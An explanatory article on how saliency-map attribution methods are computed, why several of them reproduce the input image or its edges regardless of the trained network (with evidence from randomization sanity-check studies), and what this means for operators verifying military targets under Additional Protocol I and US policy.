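# Faithfulness failures of saliency maps and what they mean for verifying military targets

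## Saliency maps and the duty to identify a target

A saliency map is an image overlay that scores each pixel or region by its supposed importance to a model's output. Machine-learning researchers use these maps to inspect image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. Developers have proposed military recognition systems with built-in maps so that an operator can check a target before an attack. Much of the maps' appeal is that anyone can read them at a glance, but it is harder to establish whether the coloured pixels mattered to the model. Since about 2018, researchers have shown that several popular methods can produce a convincing map that has little to do with the model.

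Suppose an operator is watching images from a drone. Software has cropped an image to a vehicle at the edge of a field and labelled it "2S1 self-propelled howitzer, 0.97". The 2S1 is a Soviet-designed tracked 122 mm gun that both the Russian and Ukrainian armies use. The operator presses a key, and a heat map appears over the image, red and yellow on the hull and turret and blue on the grass. A careful human analyst would probably have pointed to the same places. The operator now has to decide, perhaps within a minute, whether to pass the vehicle on as a target. What have they learned from the heat map?

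### The classifier and its 0.97

The classifier receives the square as a table of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. A grey square of 128 by 128 pixels is 16,384 numbers. The classifier, now nearly always a neural network, passes them through a chain of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights. The network processes thousands of images that people have labelled, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given the right labels a higher score. Training can produce any arithmetic that separates the classes in the training images, because nothing in the procedure specifies what a howitzer is or that the vehicle matters more than the field.

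At the end of the chain stands one number per class, the class score. If the classifier in the scene covers ten vehicles, among them a tank, a truck and a bulldozer, it produces ten class scores, which can be of any size and either sign. A last step, the softmax function, converts them into positive fractions that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(10))]

Here z(k) is the score of class k, and p(k) is the fraction shown on the screen, usually called the model's confidence. If the other nine classes all have the same score, the howitzer's confidence is 0.97 when its score is about 5.7 higher than theirs.

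The softmax score of 0.97 measures one class only relative to the other nine, because the ten scores add up to one whatever the image contains. A combine harvester belongs to none of the ten classes, yet one of them may still get a score close to one. Designers can add a "none of these" class or a rule for rejecting unfamiliar images, but either works only as well as the examples used to build it. A score of 0.97 means that the label is right about 97 times in 100 only if someone has calibrated the classifier, which means checking its outputs and, if necessary, adjusting them until labels scored at 0.97 are right about that often. Even then, this holds only for images like those used in the check.

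### Plausible and faithful

A separate procedure, called an attribution method, produces the heat map. It takes the trained network, the image and one class (here the 2S1) and assigns a number to every pixel. Display software then colors high numbers red and low ones blue. People usually take this to mean that the 0.97 depended on the red pixels, so changing them would have changed the answer, while changing the blue ones would have had little effect.

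That is a claim about the inside of the network, and the operator cannot check it by eye. They can check whether the colours fall where a person would expect. The literature on explanation therefore distinguishes faithful maps from plausible ones. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model used for this output, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A saliency map can be faithful without looking plausible, or plausible without being faithful. If every howitzer in the training images stood on the same gravel test range, the network might learn to recognise the gravel. A faithful map would then highlight the ground, which would look absurd but give the operator a useful warning. Some attribution methods might instead pick out compact objects with sharp edges, more or less regardless of the network. Such a method would highlight the turret, and the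 map would look excellent while hiding the network's reliance on gravel from the operator.

This makes plausible maps more of a problem than implausible ones, which at least lead someone to ask what went wrong with the network or the attribution method. A plausible map raises no such question and looks the same whether or not the network is sound. Developers can make matters worse without meaning to if they try several attribution methods and keep the one whose maps look most sensible. Choosing this way favors methods that make a faulty network look sound.

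### What the law requires

The operator's decision is also a legal one. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the main treaty text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military objectives, are neither civilians nor civilian objects, and have no special protection. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared on ratifying that they understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore varies with the means available, so an operator with ten minutes and a second sensor has to do more than one with neither. An on-screen tool helps the operator meet this duty only to the extent that it helps verify the target.

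Article 52(2) sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A howitzer in enemy service meets the first condition almost by definition. Whether it meets the second depends on the circumstances, since attacking a howitzer that is already burnt out rarely offers much advantage.

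Under Article 52(3), if an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. As worded, this rule concerns the use of an object whose civilian type is already clear. It does not directly address an operator who cannot tell a howitzer from a tracked tractor. That kind of doubt comes under the duty to verify, so this duty matters more in the scene than the better-known presumption. The duty also continues after planning. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

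The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its forces use a standard called positive identification. The rules card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target", and instructed soldiers who lacked that certainty to ask the next higher commander. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to have commanders presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

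Neither the card nor the manual gives a number for reasonable certainty, and the 0.97 on the screen cannot serve as one because it is a ratio computed from one square of pixels. Reasonable certainty is a person's justified belief about a target given everything they know, including where the front line runs and what other sensors have detected.

### What US policy says about explanation

The main US policy on weapons with automated functions is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness, arguing that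 the right level depends on the setting.

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A heat map may not be enough to meet this requirement, because personnel must be able to explain the system's output, and an operator who repeats the story suggested by an unfaithful map has not explained it. The requirements for operator interfaces are weaker and do not cover the reasons behind a label. Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable, receive transparent feedback on system status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The directive is firmer on testing. It requires rigorous verification and realistic trials, enough to give confidence that a system works as anticipated against adversaries who take countermeasures. Such trials help show whether the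 labels are right, with or without a map.

The directive may not apply to the scene, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, make the same distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They separate decision support systems, which recommend possible targets to commanders, from the weapons that operators later use against those targets. If the classifier runs on an unarmed surveillance drone and only recommends the vehicle, it is a decision support system. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under either definition, the people involved have a legal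 duty to verify the target.

The 2023 wording may also no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with a review every year after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each of these properties, but it does not include explainability among them. An update that followed the memorandum closely could therefore emphasize testing and control and change little in how the 2023 text treats explanation.

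In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which would require the Pentagon to keep "records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If that became law, it would be tempting to store heat maps as a record of the logic, because they are easy to produce and investigators could read them without special training. An unfaithful map would then mislead both the operator and anyone investigating a bad strike afterwards.

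### Three questions in one picture

Identifying a target from a model's output involves three questions that need different evidence: what the model used to reach its answer, whether the label is right, and whether the operator's side may lawfully attack the object. When a saliency map highlights a vehicle, an operator may treat these as one question, reasoning that the model relied on the vehicle, so it recognised the howitzer, so the vehicle is a target.

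What a model used to classify an image is a fact about the network and the image. Researchers can find it by studying the network, for example by altering parts of the image and recording how the class score changes. A faithful saliency map would show what the model used, at least roughly.

Whether the label is correct depends on what is actually in the field, not on what the model used to produce it. The network that learned to recognise gravel will still output "2S1" correctly if today's howitzer happens to stand on gravel. Even a model that relies only on the vehicle can be wrong, because an inflatable decoy also has a hull and a turret, and the 2S1 shares its running gear with a large family of Soviet tracked carriers. The heat map in the scene is especially weak evidence for the label because it covers the whole vehicle, so it would fit "tank" or "bulldozer" equally well. To support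 "howitzer" over the alternatives, a map would have to highlight a feature that they lack, and the operator would have to know what that feature was.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on many facts that are not in the image. A correctly labelled 2S1 howitzer may belong to the operator's own side or an ally. Its crew may be surrendering. It may be so close to an apartment block that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, which would make the attack unlawful even if the identification were certain. An attack based on a wrong label may still be lawful, for example if the supposed howitzer is actually an enemy tank.

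Even without a heat map, people can mistake recognizing an object for establishing that it is a lawful target. On 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours, took its driver for an Islamic State operative preparing a bombing, and called in a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had identified the car correctly but were wrong about the driver, an aid worker, and about what he had been loading into it.

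## How a saliency map is computed, and how the image itself gets into it

Any of about a dozen common attribution methods could have produced the red and yellow on the howitzer's hull, and the colours mean something different in each. With several of these methods, part of the map is a copy of the image, so the vehicle would show up even if the network had learned nothing about vehicles.

In the formulas below, x is the image, x(i) is the value of pixel i, and S(x) is the score for the 2S1 class before softmax.

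### Gradients

The simplest method computes the gradient of the class score:

G(i) = ∂S/∂x(i)

The gradient for pixel i is the rate at which the 2S1 score rises or falls as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original convention, which takes their absolute values and keeps the largest.

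The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so the pixel that did most to raise the score can look unimportant once the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a score equal to 1 − e^(−5x), where x is a single input. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the score by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

Gradient maps also tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced one likely reason by moving an image a tiny distance towards a noisy copy of itself. The two looked identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

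SG(i) = (1/n) × [G(i) for noisy copy 1 + … + G(i) for noisy copy n]

They suggested noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Current practice is similar. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, uses about 50 copies and 5 to 20% noise. Sarpong and Commey show that the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the score, as long as the software keeps the gradients' signs until after averaging.

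Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by eye. One of their criteria for a good map was that the highlights fall on the object, not the background, which tests the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

### Dividing up the score

A second group of methods tries to say how much of the class score each pixel supplied. The quickest multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

P(i) = x(i) × G(i)

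If the score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels, P(i) is exactly what pixel i adds to it. For a real network, P(i) is only an approximation, and it has the same trouble with flattened scores as the gradient. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path:

IG(i) = [x(i) − b(i)] × [average of G(i) along the straight line from b to x]

Here b is an image of fill values, often all black, that represents the absence of information. Software approximates the average with between 20 and 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. In the flattened example, the method recovers the full 0.993.

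Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score, which it calls relevance, and hands it down through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance R(j) among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i) = sum over j of { q(i,j) / [sum over k of q(k,j)] } × R(j)

In this formula, q(i,j) is the output of unit i multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit j. The formula is the basic LRP rule, one of many. A popular variant, α1β0, counts only the positive contributions.

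The basic rule often gives the same map as gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that the two maps are the same if the network contains only linear layers, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) and ReLUs. The ReLU, the usual non-linear step in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

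### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

In ordinary backpropagation, a signal travels back through a ReLU only if that unit was active, meaning that its input on the way forward was positive. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

signal passed down = signal received, if the unit was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

The aim was to keep only the evidence for the class. The maps are crisp and easy to read, but their values are no longer derivatives of the class score and have no simple meaning.

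Grad-CAM works on a much coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. Grad-CAM takes the channels of the last convolutional layer, where A(k,u,v) is the response of channel k in grid cell (u,v), and computes a weight a(k) for each channel and then a value L for each cell:

a(k) = average over all cells of ∂S/∂A(k,u,v)

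L(u,v) = max{ 0, sum over k of a(k) × A(k,u,v) }

A high L means the cell contains patterns that raise the class score on average across the whole image. The averaging can mislead because each channel gets a single weight, even if it raises the score in one corner and lowers it over the vehicle. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason. Display software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

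### Changing the image and running the classifier again

The remaining methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image with a fill value and records how far the score drops:

O(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

RISE covers many random parts at once. It runs the classifier on N randomly masked copies and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible:

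V(i) = [1/(N × p)] × sum over n of S(masked copy n) × m(n,i)

Here m(n,i) is 1 if pixel i is visible in copy n and 0 if it is hidden, and p is the chance that a pixel stays visible.

LIME first divides the image into segments, usually patches of similar colour or brightness. It then makes copies of the image with random sets of segments hidden and records the model's score for each copy. It fits a weighted sum over the visible segments to these scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. A segment's importance is its weight in this sum.

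SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If segments are added to an empty image one at a time, the Shapley value of segment i is the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Computing it exactly means running the classifier on every combination of segments, which takes 1,048,576 runs for 20 segments, so in practice software estimates it from a sample of combinations. KernelSHAP, a common version, is LIME with a particular set of weights for the combinations of hidden segments.

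| Method | Access needed | Work for one map | What one number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Change in class score per small change in the pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Weights | About 50 of each | The same, averaged over noisy copies |
| Gradient times input | Weights | One of each | The pixel's contribution, exact only for a weighted sum |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 of each | The pixel's share of the difference from the fill image |
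| LRP | Weights | One of each | The pixel's share of the score under the chosen rule |
| Guided backpropagation | Weights | One of each | No simple meaning |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Presence of patterns that raise the score on average |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Weights | Both of the above | No simple meaning |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per patch position | Drop in score when the patch is covered |
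| RISE | Outputs only | Usually thousands of runs | Average score when the pixel is visible |
| LIME | Outputs only | Hundreds to thousands of runs | The segment's weight in a fitted sum |
| SHAP | Outputs only | Hundreds of runs or more | Average change in score when the segment is added |

If a contractor delivers the classifier as a sealed product, the buyer can use only the last four methods, which are also the slowest. Sliding a 16-pixel patch in steps of 8 pixels over the 128-pixel square in the scene takes 225 runs of the classifier, while the gradient takes a single backward pass.

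### Multiplying by the image

A picture of the vehicle gets into the map most directly through the factor x(i) in gradient times input. For example, an image might have only two pixels, a bright one on the vehicle with value 9 and a dim one on the ground with value 1. If the trained model's score is 0.2 times the vehicle pixel plus 0.5 times the ground pixel, the gradient is (0.2, 0.5), and the ground pixel ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (1.8, 0.5), which moves the vehicle pixel to first place.

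If we replace the trained weights with random ones, say −0.4 and 0.3, gradient times input gives (−3.6, 0.3). In absolute values, the trained map is (1.8, 0.5) and the random one is (3.6, 0.3), so the vehicle pixel scores higher in both. If we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the vehicle pixel scores higher about 93% of the time. It is so much brighter than the ground pixel that the ground's weight must be more than nine times as large as the vehicle's, in absolute value, for the ground to score higher.

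The trained product of 1.8 is the amount the vehicle pixel contributes to the total score of 2.3, compared with a black image. But almost any weights would have ranked the vehicle pixel highest, so that ranking is very weak evidence about the weights that training produced. Occlusion with a black patch has the same weakness, because covering the vehicle pixel lowers the score by 1.8 and covering the other pixel lowers it by 0.5, the same values as the products above.

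In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by different sets of random numbers, with no network involved. They found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for sparse images, in which most pixels are zero.

This matters a great deal for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from radar echoes by day or night and in any weather. The flat metal sides and corners of a vehicle can send a strong echo back to the sensor, while grass scatters the signal and smooth ground reflects most of it away. Vehicles therefore often look bright against dark ground, and their brightest points can be far more than nine times as bright as the ground. Rescaling the data may not help. If the developers subtract an average brightness of 1.5 before training, the two pixels in the example become 7.5 and −0.5.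 Ignoring the minus sign, the vehicle pixel is now fifteen times as large as the ground pixel, up from nine times.

Multiplication can also hide parts of the image that the network relies on. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, a map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In SAR images, the same problem affects the shadow, the dark area behind a vehicle that the radar beam does not reach. The shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape, so a network could learn a lot from it. With zero as the fill value, gradient times input and integrated gradients would leave most of the shadow's interior blank, however heavily the network relied on it.

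In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much the multiplier x(i) − b(i) contributes to the map. They computed integrated gradients for an image classifier with and without the multiplier, while replacing the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third layer on. With it, the input image stayed visible in the maps, which scored almost twice as high on a standard measure of structural similarity to the original map. The multiplier had no such effect in a text classifier, because the software adds up the scores of the many numbers that encode each word, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel.

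They advise comparing the maps with and without the multiplier. This check is easy to run on a SAR system. If a vehicle disappears from the map when the multiplier is removed, it probably appeared there because it was bright in the image.

### Discarding the negative signals

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, yet it reproduces the image even more clearly. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

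Each filter in such a network is a small random pattern. A filter is active on a patch of the image only if multiplying the pattern and the patch pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives a positive number. The average of all the active filters looks like the patch, because their differences from it cancel out. An ordinary gradient multiplies each active filter by a weight from the next layer and adds up the results. These weights are random and are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, which leaves an average of the active filters that looks like the patch.

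The effect depends on filters being small, as they are in nearly all image networks. Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 random filters gave a clearer picture than a network with 70,000 hidden units and no local filters.

After training, the filters in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, respond to edges and textures, so the guided backpropagation map loses flat areas and keeps the object's outline. The class still has almost no effect on the map. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. An operator who used guided backpropagation to ask why the label was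 "2S1" would probably get the same map as one who asked about "bulldozer".

The α1β0 variant of LRP loses information about the class in a different way. Counting only positive contributions turns each layer into a table of non-negative numbers, and the map is the product of these tables. Multiplying many such tables pushes every starting point towards the same result. Suppose the relevance for "howitzer" starts as (1, 0) and the relevance for "tank" as (0, 1), and each layer passes two thirds of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. After one layer the two are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), and a viewer could not tell the maps apart.

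Sixt and colleagues proved that this convergence happens under fairly general conditions and then measured it on 200 photographs. Methods that converge produced almost identical maps for the correct class and for a random one. In one picture of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. Among the tested methods that replace the gradient with their own rule, only DeepLIFT did not converge, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. The basic LRP rule also avoids convergence because it amounts to gradient times input, but multiplying by the input brings the image into the map instead. Since these problems differ between LRP rules, a supplier who says only that a system uses LRP has left out essential information.

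In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the image-recovery result to a family of methods that includes guided backpropagation and α1β0, but argue that the maps of trained networks still carry information. In their VGG-16 examples, the leaves and branches around a bird disappear while the bird's edges stay. They attribute this to the background not activating units in the higher layers. On this reading, the map shows which parts of the image got through the network. That could be useful to a developer, and might even expose a network whose higher layers respond to gravel. It does not help an operator who needs to know why the network produced "howitzer" and not "tank", because the map looks nearly the same for both.

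### Convolution as an edge filter

Even the plain gradient can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a final sum, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. Inside any evenly bright or dark area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It changes only at edges, where the pattern changes.

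A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the row is 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, where the 9s are the vehicle and the 1s are ground that continues on both sides, and an arbitrary, untrained filter computes twice the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand one. Its output is positive everywhere except at the last vehicle pixel and the first ground pixel to its right, where it is 2 − 9 = −7 and the ReLU sets it to zero. The gradient of the sum is 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, −1, −1, 1. The first vehicle pixel has the same gradient as the ground to its left, and only the four pixels around the vehicle's right edge stand out.

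Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it. They also compared saliency maps from a large photo classifier with the output of an ordinary edge detector, a decades-old image-processing tool that uses no training data and no model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, especially those from guided backpropagation. A neat outline of a turret is therefore no evidence that the network used the turret, because an edge detector can produce the same outline. The similarity does not prove that an attribution method ignores the network, however, since the network may use edges too.

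Outlines in a map may even be misleading about what the network used. Sixt and colleagues cite experiments in which photo classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, so that they classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant". A map that traces the contours would suggest that they relied more on shape. LIME can also produce outlines, because the segments it scores usually follow the edges in the image. If one segment happens to cover the hull, any importance it receives will appear in the exact shape of the hull.

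### From numbers to colours

The display software performs the last steps, and few operators will know what they are. It usually starts by taking absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures for photographs. This makes sense because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign, even though the ball matters equally in both. But taking absolute values also makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it. In the two-pixel example with random weights, the vehicle pixel lowers the score by 3.6 and still appears as the strongest highlight.

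Next, the software rescales each map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. The trained map (1.8, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.28) and the random one becomes (1, 0.08). The vehicle is now equally red in both, and the screen no longer shows that the vehicle's original values differed by a factor of two. Rescaling also gives every map a red area, even if no pixel has much effect on the score. Many tools first cap extreme values, often at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a handful of pixels would leave the rest of the map almost black. In a 128-by-128-pixel image, a cap at the 99th percentile gives the top 164 or so pixels the same colour, however much their values differ.

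Grad-CAM maps also have to be enlarged to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. For the 128-pixel square in the scene, it would have 4 by 4. The software stretches these 16 numbers over 16,384 pixels and blends smoothly between them, which produces a soft glow. Nearly all of the glow's shape comes from the blending, so it is less detailed than it looks, and it cannot separate a gun barrel from the hull or the hull from the ground beside it. Cropping adds to the problem, because the software in the scene has already centred the image on the vehicle, and a broad glow anywhere near the middle will cover it.

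## What happens to the map when the network's weights are randomized

A vehicle can appear in a saliency map because of the image, its edges or the display software. To find out how much of the map comes from the network, a tester can erase what the network has learned and generate the map again. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in 2018, which researchers have used and debated ever since.

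In the weight randomization test, the tester computes a saliency map with the trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes a second map for the same image and class. The randomization erases everything the network learned about howitzers, so its 2S1 score becomes arbitrary. If the two maps look the same, the first one cannot have depended much on training.

In the label randomization test, the tester trains a second network on the same images after shuffling their labels, so that a picture of a howitzer may be labelled a truck or a bulldozer. The second network can only memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If an attribution method gives the same map for both networks, the map contains no information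 about what distinguishes howitzers from trucks.

Neither test requires knowing what the correct map looks like, which is an advantage because people rarely know in advance which pixels a network uses.

### The 2018 results

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. They also trained a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST's small pictures of clothing.

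The weights were randomized in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and moves back towards the image, one layer or block of layers at a time, until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. Layer-by-layer randomization randomizes a single layer and leaves the others as trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on.

The researchers compared the maps by eye and with three measures. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from least to most important. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture.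 When the researchers compared real maps with random noise, every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a clearly positive value means a real resemblance.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, which Adebayo and colleagues counted as a pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network, however many of its weights were random. In one example, an Inception v4 network had been trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. After all its weights were replaced with random numbers, its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original. This fits the mathematical result that guided backpropagation approximately copies the image.

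Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends on the similarity measure. Its SSIM score on Inception v3 was about as high as those of the two methods that failed. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often zero over large areas, and SSIM treats two flat patches of equal brightness as identical.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity was measured. A photographed bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values also showed the maps' resemblance to the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

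An example with eight pixels shows how both can happen. Suppose the trained network gives four vehicle pixels the scores +9, +8, −9 and −8, and four ground pixels +2, +1, −2 and −1. After randomization, the vehicle pixels have −8, +9, +8 and −9, and the ground pixels −1, +2, +1 and −2. The signed rank correlation between the two maps is zero, but every vehicle pixel still has a larger absolute value than every ground pixel, so a display of absolute values would show a bright vehicle on dark ground both times.

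Adebayo and colleagues ran the label randomization test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped, but the digit remained easy to see. An analyst could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network was trained on random labels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues later repeated the test on MNIST with integrated gradients. The digit was still visible when they multiplied by the input, but without that step the maps looked random.

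### Signed scores and black pixels

Earlier that year, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had made the broader claim that random networks produce maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*, arguing that for their method the similarity came from taking absolute values and from counting pixels that could only be zero.

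With a black fill image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels before the network plays any part. If two otherwise unrelated maps of positive scores share a fraction z of zeros, their expected rank correlation works out as

r = 3z / [3z + (1 − z)²]

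The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Clipping a SAR image's dark background to zero would inflate the correlation in the same way.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then settled at about 0.4. Even this remaining correlation came from the image, because multiplying the digits by random numbers, with no network, gave 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. In maps with separate colours for positive and negative scores, parts of an "8" switched from one colour to the other.

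The sum of the scores, S(x) − S(b), also shrank towards zero when the weights were randomized. An operator would not see this change, because the display software rescales every map.

In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues report both signed and absolute correlations. They concede that rescaling hides the sum of the scores, but argue that viewers could not have seen it anyway. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy and that better displays needed more work.

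The objection is right that integrated gradients responds to the weights, and a developer who works with the signed scores can use that. This is much less useful to an operator looking at a red and blue heat map, particularly if the software has taken absolute values. The outline of the vehicle survives randomization, and the operator looks for that outline. It can survive even when the signed correlation is low. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared maps with and without the multiplier, the rank correlation was near zero for both, although only one set had lost the object.

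### When there is only one thing to highlight

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too, because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be no evidence against the attribution method. Many ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem because they show a single object in the middle.

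In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of image x as an average over tasks:

effect(x) = sum over tasks t of P(t given x) × [map from the network trained on t − map from the random network]

The original test covers only the natural task for each set of images. To include other tasks, researchers designed some in which a trained network has something to ignore. In one, the network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. They also added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Finally, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair as an espresso.

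Guided backpropagation now performed much better. On the paired photographs, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. In the example maps, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did about equally well. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. Their evidence is fairly thin, since they tried only two methods and judged the maps by eye.

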